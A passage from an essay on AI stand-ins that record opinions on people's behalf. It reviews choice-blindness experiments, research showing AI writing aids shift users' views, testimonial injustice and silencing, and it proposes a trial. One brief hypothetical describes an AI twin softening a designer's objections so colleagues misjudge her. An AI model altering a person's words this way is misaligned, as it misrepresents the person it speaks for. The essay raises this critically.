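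The association could object to the first premise on the ground that Ruth's own stand-in made the guess. That is a fair point about the original answer, but the association chose to file the answer as her view, removed the word "likely" and extended it from concerts to all evening events. The premise does not apply to the council or the repairs contractor, which only received copies. They may have no way to investigate the dispute, but they can stop using the entry and refer the matter to the association.

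The second premise can also be false. The association may have thrown away the stand-in's note while the software company kept the logs, so neither Ruth nor the association can easily prove where the entry came from. If Ruth had to prove it, the association would benefit from its own poor records. Requiring the association to delete entries it cannot verify would give it a reason to keep labels showing where they came from.

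To verify Ruth's position, the association should also have to find something that she herself said or wrote. Asking the stand-in again would not be enough, because it would probably repeat its guess. Consumer advocates have long complained that lenders "verify" a disputed debt merely by checking that it matches their own database.

The third premise is strongest for what Ruth thinks now. She may misremember what she thought in April, or forget something she said. If the association found an April email in which she wrote "please, no concerts", the email would be better evidence of her view at the time than her November letter. The letter would still be the better guide to whom to invite next, so the association should treat it as an update, not a correction.

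People might also deny a view they really held because it had become inconvenient. How much this matters depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *q* be the share of denials that are dishonest, *H* the harm of rejecting an honest denial, and *D* the harm of accepting a dishonest one. Accepting every denial does less harm than rejecting every denial when

*q × D < (1 − q) × H*.

If rejecting an honest denial does four times as much harm as accepting a dishonest one, the association should accept all denials as long as fewer than 80% are dishonest. If the reverse is true, the limit falls to 20%. Film nights are close to the first case, because someone who lies to get an invitation gains little more than a film. But suppose the stand-ins had agreed to a new lift, and each flat that agreed owed £300. Many residents would then have a reason to disown their stand-in's answer, and the association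 could reasonably ask for more than a denial. It would also have to ask whether the stand-ins had authority to commit anyone to pay.

Others may have relied on the entry in the meantime. The association may have planned its autumn programme around it, or hired a smaller screen because it expected fewer people. Correcting the record of Ruth's view does not require the association to hold the film nights again or reopen a vote. But if the mistake has cost someone money, there is a good case for making the association bear the loss, because it could easily have asked Ruth, and she could not correct an entry she didn't know about. That case would be weaker if she had read the entry in April, understood how the association would use it and said nothing.

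Investigating disputes should be manageable even for a small housing association. It would have to investigate only disputed entries, and residents whose views it had guessed correctly would have little reason to dispute them. In Ruth's case, a clerk could search for her name in the association's emails and consultation replies. If the search found only two emails about maintenance, the clerk could replace the entry with what Ruth said in her letter.

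A manager who expected Ruth to complain about noise, whatever she said, could still record that as his prediction but not as her view. She could challenge the evidence for it.

Ruth couldn't start until she learned that the entry existed. She could then send a single letter asking for her data and their source, disputing the entry, demanding that nobody use it in the meantime, and asking the association to notify everyone who had a copy. She had estimated that correcting the entry would take her eight hours. If the association had to prove that the entry was accurate and notify the recipients itself, she could save the hour and a half she would have spent showing that it was wrong and the three hours she would have spent chasing copies. She would spend most of the remaining three and a half hours checking that the stand-in didn't make the same guess again.

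## Whether people come to accept a position they never held

Suppose that when Ruth asks about the film nights, the clerk shows her the entry and says, "It says here that you oppose evening events. Is that right?" The consultation was seven months ago, and she has never paid much attention to her stand-in. She says, "Well, I suppose I do like a quiet evening." Because of that answer, the clerk marks the stand-in's guess "confirmed by resident".

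Her answer supports the entry only if she would probably have rejected a false one. Suppose the association starts out 75% sure of the entry, which is odds of 3:1, and residents agree with a correct entry 95% of the time. If they agree with a false entry 10% of the time, the odds after Ruth's yes are

*3 × 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 28.5, or a probability of about 97%*.

In experiments where researchers secretly reversed people's political answers, people accepted about half of the reversals. If people also agree with false entries half the time, the probability that an entry they agree with is true is only 85%, or odds of 5.7:1.

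### Experiments on choice blindness

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that a choice presented as yours is not the one you made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the count included people who later said they had suspected something. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face in their hand, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others praised the woman's smile when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn face, so they were evidently still describing their real choice.

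Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions, which matter more to most people than which of two strangers is more attractive. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. When people turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements peeled away and left reversed versions beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should.

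The researchers then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unmistakably for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed reversals more often when they had given a strong rating, but they still missed almost a third when their original rating was at either end of the scale.

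Those who did notice hardly ever suspected a trick. They said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. If Ruth reacted like this, the clerk would fix her entry and assume the error was hers, and nobody would check the software.

### Whether the change lasts

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, followed people for a week after a similar deception. In two experiments, 140 and 232 participants used a tablet to rate 12 political proposals from 0 to 100. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half only had to read out where they stood, while the rest also had to explain why. Anyone could press a button to change an answer.

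Participants rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The researchers told them about the altered answers only after the last rating. The table shows how many of the new ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer.

| What happened to the original answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
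|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row overstates the effect because people tended to accept false answers on issues where they had felt less sure. Their views on these issues were mostly nearer the middle of the scale, where a small change can move an answer to the other side. Combining the accepted and corrected answers gives a fairer comparison, because the tablet chose at random which ones to alter. A week later, about 26% of all altered answers in the first experiment and 27% in the second were on the opposite side, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered ones. So the alteration changed the person's side in roughly 10 to 14 cases out of 100, which is still a lot for a conversation of a few minutes in which the experimenter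 did not argue for anything.

Giving their own reasons seems to have affected how far participants' attitudes moved. Among people who only read out their answers, accepting a false answer moved their attitude about 17 points further than correcting it did, measured a few minutes later. Among those who also gave reasons, the gap was about 10 points larger. How long they talked made no clear difference. A friendly clerk might well ask Ruth, "What is it about evening events that you don't like?" On this evidence, that question could do more harm than reading her the entry.

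### When people notice

Not every study has found lasting effects. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in how people in Argentina intended to vote, although an earlier Swedish study had found one. People were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they didn't report the alteration. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 25 people rated faces again about two weeks after the swaps. According to Strandberg and colleagues, the initial shift in preference did not last.

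A more basic objection is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 64 people, who each saw eight swaps on a computer. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, 41 participants spoke up about 56% of the swaps. When asked at the end whether anything had seemed special about the experiment, 30 of the 41 mentioned the swaps before anyone had explained them. They could later pick out 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not they said anything, which suggests surprise.

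Many people who had reported only some of the swaps said they had at first suspected a wrong key press or a computer error. Most of those who had reported none said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and they invented reasons to fit. In the second experiment, which used black-and-white faces, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. So people probably do fail to notice some swaps when the options are hard to remember.

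The clerk hears a yes whether Ruth has missed the mistake or is too polite to mention it, so the association has the same problem. The difference matters for Ruth, because a person who knowingly goes along with an error may keep her own view. But politeness does not easily explain why some of the Swedish participants still gave different answers a week later, unless they wanted to stay consistent with what they had told the experimenter.

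People are also more willing to report a swap when they have a reason to distrust the person showing them the answer. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted a computer task with a fake error message. An actor playing the researcher then either fixed it confidently or admitted that he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44% of people who had seen the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had seen the competent one. By the last swap the difference was no longer statistically significant, and each group had fewer than 30 people.

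How much caring about a choice helps people notice that it has been changed is less clear. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites research in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and adults caught nearly all changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no effect of personal relevance.

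People may be especially poor at noticing swaps in text written by AI. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people picked the better response from pairs of AI responses and detected only 9% of 200 swaps. Unlike them, a Habermolt user has a personal stake in the text, because it gives an opinion in her name, but she is also judging fluent prose that she didn't write.

### How a stand-in's record differs

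In all of these experiments, people had answered for themselves shortly before the researchers presented altered answers as the participants' own. Ruth never gave an answer, and she may know that a machine answered for her. These differences could make her either more or less likely than the participants to accept a position she never held.

Ruth might be more likely to accept the entry because she has no answer of her own to remember. Participants who had disagreed with a proposal five minutes earlier could compare the screen with that memory, yet they still accepted the false answer about half the time. Ruth would have to compare the entry with what she now thinks about "evening events", a category she may never have considered. After seven months, she might also assume that she had said something like it and forgotten. While the tablet's changes were arbitrary, a stand-in's guess usually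 sounds plausible. A 71-year-old who has heard all her life that older people like peace and quiet may find the entry easy to believe.

On the other hand, if the clerk told her that software had made the guess, she could reject it without admitting a mistake or accusing anyone of making one. The experiment with the incompetent researcher suggests that doubts about the source help people speak up. Ruth also has a definite view about the concerts, and in the Swedish experiments people corrected more of the answers they had felt sure about. She came to the office because she wanted to be invited to the film nights, so an entry saying the opposite should seem odd to her.

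However, research on AI writing aids suggests that knowing a machine produced the words does little to stop them from influencing people's views. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Those who wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar shifts on other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

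These people were working out what to say while the assistant suggested wording, which is a more active process than checking a three-word record on a clerk's screen. Their situation is closer to that of someone whose stand-in drafts a whole opinion, with arguments, and asks them to edit or approve it. Both kinds of experiment expose people to a false or slanted position only briefly, whereas a stand-in might present the same one to its user for years.

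None of these studies tested a stand-in's record, so any prediction about Ruth is a judgement. She would probably reject an entry that said she opposed the concerts, because she has a firm view and a reason for it. She would be much more likely to accept one about bingo, which she has never thought about. If she did, the association would have a "confirmed" preference that she did not hold before the clerk read it to her.

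### Asking before showing

The practical remedy is to ask for the person's view before showing her the record. At the housing office, this would take four steps:

1. Without mentioning the entry, the clerk asks about particular events: "Would you like to hear about film nights? What did you think of the courtyard concerts?" He accepts "I don't mind" and "I've never thought about it" as answers.
2. He writes down what Ruth says, in her words, with the date.
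3. He shows her the entry and explains that software produced it.
4. If the two differ, her own answer replaces the guess. If she changes her answer after seeing the entry, he keeps both versions and notes the order.

The second step, writing the answer down, is essential. Participants in the choice blindness experiments accepted false answers even though they had all given their own first. The researchers could detect this only because they had kept the original answers. If the clerk asks Ruth what she thinks but doesn't write down her answer before showing her the entry, Ruth may talk herself into agreeing with it, and neither of them may notice.

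Keeping both versions also leaves room for people to change their minds. Ruth might read an entry about late-night noise, remember the young family downstairs and sincerely decide that the concerts should finish earlier. Her change of mind would not show that the stand-in had been right about her views in April.

The same order would work on a deliberation platform. Habermolt's weekly email links users to something their agent has done, so they see the agent's version first. Habermolt could instead ask them the question and reveal the agent's opinion only after they had typed a sentence of their own. This takes more effort than pressing an approve button, and some users would ignore the email. But the platform would learn more about its agents' accuracy from a few independent answers than from many approvals. A user's informed approval might still count as ratification and settle whether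 a vote stands.

Asking first has drawbacks too. A person with no opinion may invent one to be helpful, so "I've never thought about it" has to be an acceptable answer. The questions can also steer her, and asking "You wouldn't want concerts under your window, would you?" would be no better than reading out the entry.

The association cannot always question Ruth before she sees the entry. She is entitled to a copy of her data, and the office should not withhold it until she has answered a questionnaire. If she has already read the entry, the clerk can ask about particular events instead of asking whether the entry is right. If her answers agree with the entry, he should treat them as weaker evidence than if she had given them before reading it.

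## Whether people stop speaking for themselves

Asking Ruth what she thinks before showing her the entry only works if she still answers. Suppose the association holds four more consultations, and none of the summaries include Ruth's real view. The staff may not have asked her, because they already had an answer on file. They may have asked, read her reply and believed the file instead. She may have replied but left out the part she expected them to misread. Or she may have decided that writing to the housing office was not worth her time.

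The summaries look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. An invitation would be enough if nobody had asked Ruth, but it would achieve nothing if staff didn't believe her replies. The explanation could also be harmless, since Ruth may have corrected her stand-in, trust it and be glad to have her evenings back.

### Not being asked and not being believed

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when listeners give a person's word less credit than it deserves because of a prejudice about that person's group. In the pre-emptive form, nobody thinks to ask people from that group, so they never get the chance to speak.

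Ruth's missing film-night invitations have the same result, even if nobody at the association is prejudiced. The events officer may believe that people in their seventies love a late film. He didn't ask Ruth because her file already contained an answer, which a model had guessed from her age. *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* (Warman, 2021) quotes Fricker's definition of a prejudicial stereotype, which usually involves a culpable resistance to counter-evidence that comes from a bad emotional investment in the belief. Nobody is emotionally invested in Ruth's entry, and clerks disregard counter-evidence because they trust the file more than a letter. One could therefore call the association careless rather than unjust, but the harm to Ruth would be the same.

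Fricker is most concerned with prejudices that follow a person from one part of life to another, such as those about race or sex. A clerk's mistake about one tenant would normally stay in one office. But the lettings team, the repairs contractor and the council all have copies of Ruth's entry, so she may meet the same mistake at all three.

Not asking residents can also be a kindness, since few want ten questionnaires a year. Bonagiri and colleagues accept that simulating people's reactions can prevent harm, for example when testing a treatment on the patient would be dangerous. They object when institutions treat the simulation as a substitute for the people, sometimes because real participation would be slower, cost more or meet resistance.

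Even when someone asks the person, their answer may count for less than the model's. Bonagiri and colleagues call this an epistemic authority shift, in which people start to trust a model over the person herself about what she thinks or feels. Diego, their hypothetical patient, might say that involving his family in his treatment would be harmful, while the clinic's model predicts otherwise. His therapist might then interpret his disagreement as a symptom that the model had predicted. The therapist would then be treating both agreement and disagreement as support for the prediction, so nothing Diego said could count against it.

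The therapist could be right about the treatment, and a model might forecast better than a depressed man how he would cope with his family's involvement. But he may not want them involved even if it would help him, and an accurate forecast is no reason to overrule him about what he wants. Ruth's dispute with the association is only about what she wants.

Telling people that someone doesn't speak for you may not stop them from listening to that person. Townsend and Lupin discuss cases in which others treat someone as a group's spokesperson even though neither that person nor the group accepts the role, and may continue to do so however often the person protests. Ruth could have a similar problem if she disowned her stand-in and the association kept consulting it.

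### Saying less and giving up

Dotson (2011), in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, examined how listeners silence people from oppressed groups. One of the practices she identified is testimonial smothering, in which a speaker cuts her testimony down to what her audience has shown it can understand. As Warman explains, she typically does so under three conditions:

1. The audience could easily misunderstand what she has to say, and the false beliefs that result could do harm.
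2. The audience has shown her that it can't understand such testimony properly.
3. This failure comes, or seems to come, from a harmful kind of ignorance that is linked to the audience's social position.

Warman uses this account to explain why many women who have experienced domestic violence don't tell their doctors. Research he reviews found that most would not volunteer the information, though many would prefer the doctor to ask. Women who did speak often met disbelief, blame or criticism. Warman's explanation is a philosopher's interpretation of those findings. He didn't test it, and fear of a violent partner could also explain why women don't tell.

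Ruth has far less at stake, but the pattern could be similar. If she writes to object to the locked gate, a clerk who has read "opposes evening events" may take her letter as another complaint about evenings, and she may lose more invitations. The office has already misread her once, apparently because of what it assumes about people her age. So she writes only, "I'd love to come to the film nights." The association corrects its entry but doesn't learn that she objects to the locked gate.

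Warman thinks the second condition is too strict, because people can reasonably expect a listener to misunderstand them even if it hasn't happened yet. If Ruth tells a neighbour of the same age what happened to her, the neighbour may start leaving things out of his own letters. A wrong record could therefore affect people who have no record of their own.

Software can also soften what people say. In another of Bonagiri and colleagues' examples, a designer named Maya has an AI twin that softens objections she would have stated directly. Her colleagues come to see her as more agreeable than she is, and the softened messages are then used to train the twin. Encouraging Maya to speak more openly would not help, because she has not chosen to hold anything back.

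A person can stop speaking for herself even when her audience understands and believes her. McWilliams (2024) argues in *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice* that injustice can lie in how audiences react to people, not only in whether they hear, understand and believe them. The housing office might accept everything in Ruth's letter and apologise, but not change the entry because nobody has time. Ruth might stop writing after the third such apology.

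An institution's expectations can have the same effect. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a system predicting that Diego will drop out of therapy. The prediction makes his clinicians cautious with him, which makes him trust them less, and he does drop out.

### When speaking up is worth the trouble

In a simple model, Ruth speaks when

*chance of changing the outcome × value of changing it > cost of speaking*.

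Suppose she values a change at 100 and the effort of writing a letter at 10, in the same units. If she thinks her letter has a 30% chance of making a difference, it is worth 30 to her and she writes it. The office replies by quoting the entry back at her, and she lowers her estimate to 8%. Another letter would be worth 8, less than the effort of writing it, so she stays silent, even though she cares as much about the outcome as before and writing is no harder. With these numbers, she stops writing once her estimate falls below 10%.

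| Situation | Chance | Value | Cost | Chance × value | Speaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth before the office quotes the entry | 30% | 100 | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Ruth afterwards | 8% | 100 | 10 | 8 | No |
| Ruth after an insulting entry | 8% | 200 | 10 | 16 | Yes |
| A neighbour who finds writing difficult | 30% | 100 | 40 | 30 | No |
| The same neighbour with a tool that helps her write | 30% | 100 | 5 | 30 | Yes |

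The third row shows how a wrong record can make someone speak up. If the entry read "too frail for late evenings", Ruth might care more about removing those words from her file than about the film. Doubling the value of objecting would make it worthwhile for her again, although she still expects to fail. But speaking up in this way can harm the person who does it. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) cites research in which a heightened determination to defy or uphold racial stereotypes led to distress and self-neglect. It also lists the opposite reaction, in which people avoid situations for fear of confirming a stereotype. A record could therefore lead some people to speak up more and others less, while the average hardly changed.

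The chance in the model is Ruth's own estimate. If the office would have acted on 30% of such letters, her estimate of 8% is too low, but she won't find out unless she writes. The association gets a false impression too. Suppose it has wrong entries for 15 of its 60 flats, and 12 of those households decide complaining is pointless. The manager hears from three and may conclude that 5% of the entries are wrong, when the real figure is 25%.

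Some experimental evidence supports the part of the model about the chance of success. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, those who expected their views to have more influence were more likely to express them. Conscientiousness and confidence in their ability to speak up also predicted who spoke, so people with the same chance of success may still act differently.

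Research on employees suggests that the model's account of silence is too simple. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* combined earlier studies and found that speaking up and holding back were only weakly related, with an average correlation of −0.15, so someone who often speaks up may also hold back a lot. Employees' belief that they could make a difference was more closely related to how much they spoke up, while how safe they felt was more closely related to how much they held back. A six-month survey found the same pattern. This fits Ruth's letter, in which she asked for film nights and kept quiet about the gate. If an association persuaded residents that their letters mattered, it might receive more of them but still not hear what people were afraid to say.

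How hard it is to speak up also depends on what people have to say. Across three studies, *The Social Aftershocks of Voice* found that employees tended to feel proud after suggesting improvements and anxious after raising concerns. Telling the housing office that its file is wrong is more like raising a concern. Ruth might find it easier to answer "What would you like in the spring programme?" than "Do you wish to dispute your entry?", even if her reply were the same.

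### Being heard after the decision

People may value being heard even if it changes nothing. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, an experimenter set students a goal for a piece of work. Some students could give their opinion before he set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, too late to influence the goal, still thought it was fairer than did those who had no say.

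The model can include this as a benefit that Ruth gets from speaking, whatever happens. If that benefit is worth 5 to her, even the letter with an 8% chance is worth 13 in total, so she writes it. The association could therefore keep some residents talking just by listening politely. But it could also plan the film nights from its file, invite comments afterwards and be judged fair without correcting any entries.

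*Action or opportunity* found that having the chance to speak predicted how fair people thought a procedure was, but actually speaking did not. This suggests that a stand-in's edit button may make users feel fairly treated even if they never press it. If Habermolt's users said in a survey that the platform was fair, they might only mean that they approve of having the button.

Politely asking people for their opinions may stop working when they suspect that it is a pretence. In a survey of 137 employees and 14 managers at a Dutch healthcare organisation, employees who thought their managers asked for opinions without intending to consider them spoke up less, and their teams had more conflict. A survey can't establish the cause as firmly as an experiment, and people who dislike their managers may report both problems. Still, a student in a laboratory comments once on one goal, while Ruth's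 association would ask her repeatedly, and she could see from the next programme whether her answers had made any difference.

Most of this research comes from Western countries, usually the United States, and the effects of voice may differ elsewhere. It also concerns people who dealt with a manager or an experimenter. Residents who expect little from software might be less resentful when it ignores them, or they might feel insulted that nobody had read their letters.

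### The older debate about speaking for others

One response to these risks would be to ban stand-ins and let everyone speak for themselves. Philosophers have debated a similar rule for people who speak on behalf of others. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. Some feminists had concluded that it is not, and that people should stay respectfully silent and work for conditions in which others can speak and be heard.

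Her essay, published in German as *Das Problem, für andere zu sprechen*, describes a theorist who was due to lecture on a debate about postmodern politics. He announced that, as a white man, he didn't feel able to speak for the feminist and postcolonial perspectives in it, and lectured on architecture instead. The audience, which included many white women and members of oppressed national minorities, was disappointed, and nobody else got to speak in his place.

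Alcoff argued against a general rule of refusing to speak for others. Some people are heard only when others speak up for them, so a blanket refusal can abandon them. She also doubted that anyone can speak purely for herself, because what a person says about her own life affects how others see people like her. And refusing to speak may mainly protect the speaker from criticism. Philosophy Talk's *Who Speaks For You?* (2024) gives the everyday example of a citizen who stands up for her neighbours at a council meeting. Few people would object merely because nobody had elected her.

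Alcoff proposed four questions for people who want to speak for others, instead of a ban. They should ask why they want to speak, how their own position affects what they say, whether they are accountable for it, and what effect their words will have. Ruth's stand-in does worse on these questions than the neighbour at the council meeting. The stand-in answered because the association wanted a full table of replies. It guessed from text written largely by people other than Ruth, and it can't be accountable for anything. The association can be accountable, and it can ask Ruth what effect the words had.

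Saying who is speaking doesn't settle these questions either. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others Redux*, Kulick observes that academic texts about disability almost always include a statement about the author's own relationship to disability. He left one out of his own book and examined what such statements are for. The same question applies to an "answered by AI" label, which doesn't give Ruth a chance to disagree.

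### People who find it hard to speak

The best argument for stand-ins is that they could help people who already go unheard. Low and colleagues hope that delegated deliberation could include people who lack the time or access to take part directly. A night-shift worker can't attend a seven o'clock meeting, and a shy tenant may attend every meeting without saying a word. A stand-in might get their views heard, and they would lose little by using one because they rarely speak for themselves at meetings now.

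People who use communication aids, such as devices that speak typed words aloud, offer more direct evidence. Composing a sentence with these aids can take so long that the conversation moves on before the sentence is ready. In *The less I type, the better* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues had 12 adults who use such aids try tools based on a language model. The tools could expand a short reply, turn a few words into a request, or answer using background information about the user. Participants saw that this could save time and effort, but they wanted the phrases to match their own way of speaking. The study was small, tested early tools, and was too short to show whether participants took part in more conversations.

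These users were present and could reject a phrase before anyone heard it. The neighbour in the last row of the table gets the same kind of help, which makes speaking easier but leaves the decision to her. A stand-in that answers while she is asleep also saves her effort, but the association hears a guess. A single product can do both, so the useful distinction is whether the person sees the words before they count as hers.

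Bonagiri and colleagues point out that if aids like these become necessary for work, education or health care, people who can't afford them will be excluded. They want everyone to have access to the important benefits and to be able to refuse such systems without losing services. Both protections matter in Ruth's building. Her neighbour may need a tool to answer consultations at all, while Ruth should be able to answer by letter without the association counting her as not having replied.

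Suppose 12 of the 60 households usually answer a consultation. If everyone leaves it to stand-ins and a quarter of the guesses are wrong, the association gets 45 correct answers instead of 12. But about three of the 12 households that used to answer for themselves now have a wrong answer recorded. The other 12 wrong answers come from households that used to be silent, and the association may now think it has heard from them. Low and colleagues warn that this kind of misrepresentation could distort a group's decisions while giving the appearance of broad participation.

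Delegation also has a drawback that better guesses would not remove. Deliberation is partly meant to let people change their minds when they hear one another's reasons. If Ruth's stand-in attends the meeting, she may never hear the father downstairs explain that his baby wakes at the first drumbeat, and he may never hear why she wants the gate open. Low and colleagues note that users might still change their views after reading a summary, but say that existing platforms can't show how much this happens.

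### A trial that would measure the effect

None of these studies measured whether people speak less after an AI system has recorded a view for them. The workplace research concerns managers, the philosophical accounts concern human listeners, and the choice blindness experiments looked at what people believed, not whether they spoke up later. A trial with three arms could test it directly:

1. Researchers ask volunteers for their views on a dozen local issues and store the answers privately. They keep only people who disagree, on at least one issue, with what a model guesses from their age and address.
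2. Some weeks later, each person receives an invitation to a consultation on one of those issues. The researchers assign people at random to see no recorded position, a correct one taken from their own earlier answer, or the model's stereotyped guess.
3. Everyone has the same opportunity to comment, and the page explains that an AI system produced any position on file.
4. A month later, everyone receives an invitation to a consultation on an unrelated issue, with no position on file.

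| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do people speak at all? | Share who comment on the first consultation |
| Do they say less than they mean? | Share of the points in their earlier answer that appear in the comment |
| Do they give up? | Share who comment a month later |
| Do they expect to be ignored? | Their estimate of the chance that a comment will change the outcome |
| Does the group get their view right? | Match between their earlier answer and the position finally counted for them |

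How much people speak would be a poor measure of success on its own, because someone whose record is correct may have nothing to add and loses little by staying silent. It would be worrying if people in the stereotyped arm were as quiet as those in the correct arm but the final positions were wrong. Comparing the correct arm with the arm without records would show whether people speak less simply because something is already on file.

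The stereotyped guesses would all be wrong, so a drop in comments could come from the error or from the insult. A fourth arm, with wrong answers chosen at random, would help separate the two. Chien and Danks suggest existing questionnaires for some of the possible reactions, including one on social anxiety for people who fear confirming a stereotype. Such a questionnaire may be too general to detect the effect of one line in a file. Chien and Danks also warn that repeated surveys bias results, so the researchers should rely mainly on what people write and give any questionnaires at the end.

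Suppose 30% of people would comment without a record, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 20%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, they would need about 290 people in each arm, or roughly 880 in all. Ruth's association is too small for this, but a large landlord or a deliberation platform could recruit enough people. The researchers would have to keep the false positions out of real decisions, explain them to participants afterwards and delete them, since brief exposure to a false answer has changed some people's views for at least a week.

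The trial would not show whether staff believe people who do speak, because residents can't observe that. In a second experiment, researchers could give housing officers the same letter from a tenant, along with one of three files. The tenant's recorded position would be missing from one file, agree with the letter in another and contradict it in the third. If officers who saw the contradictory file were less likely to act on the letter, the researchers could add a line to that file saying software had guessed the position, and see whether the difference disappeared.
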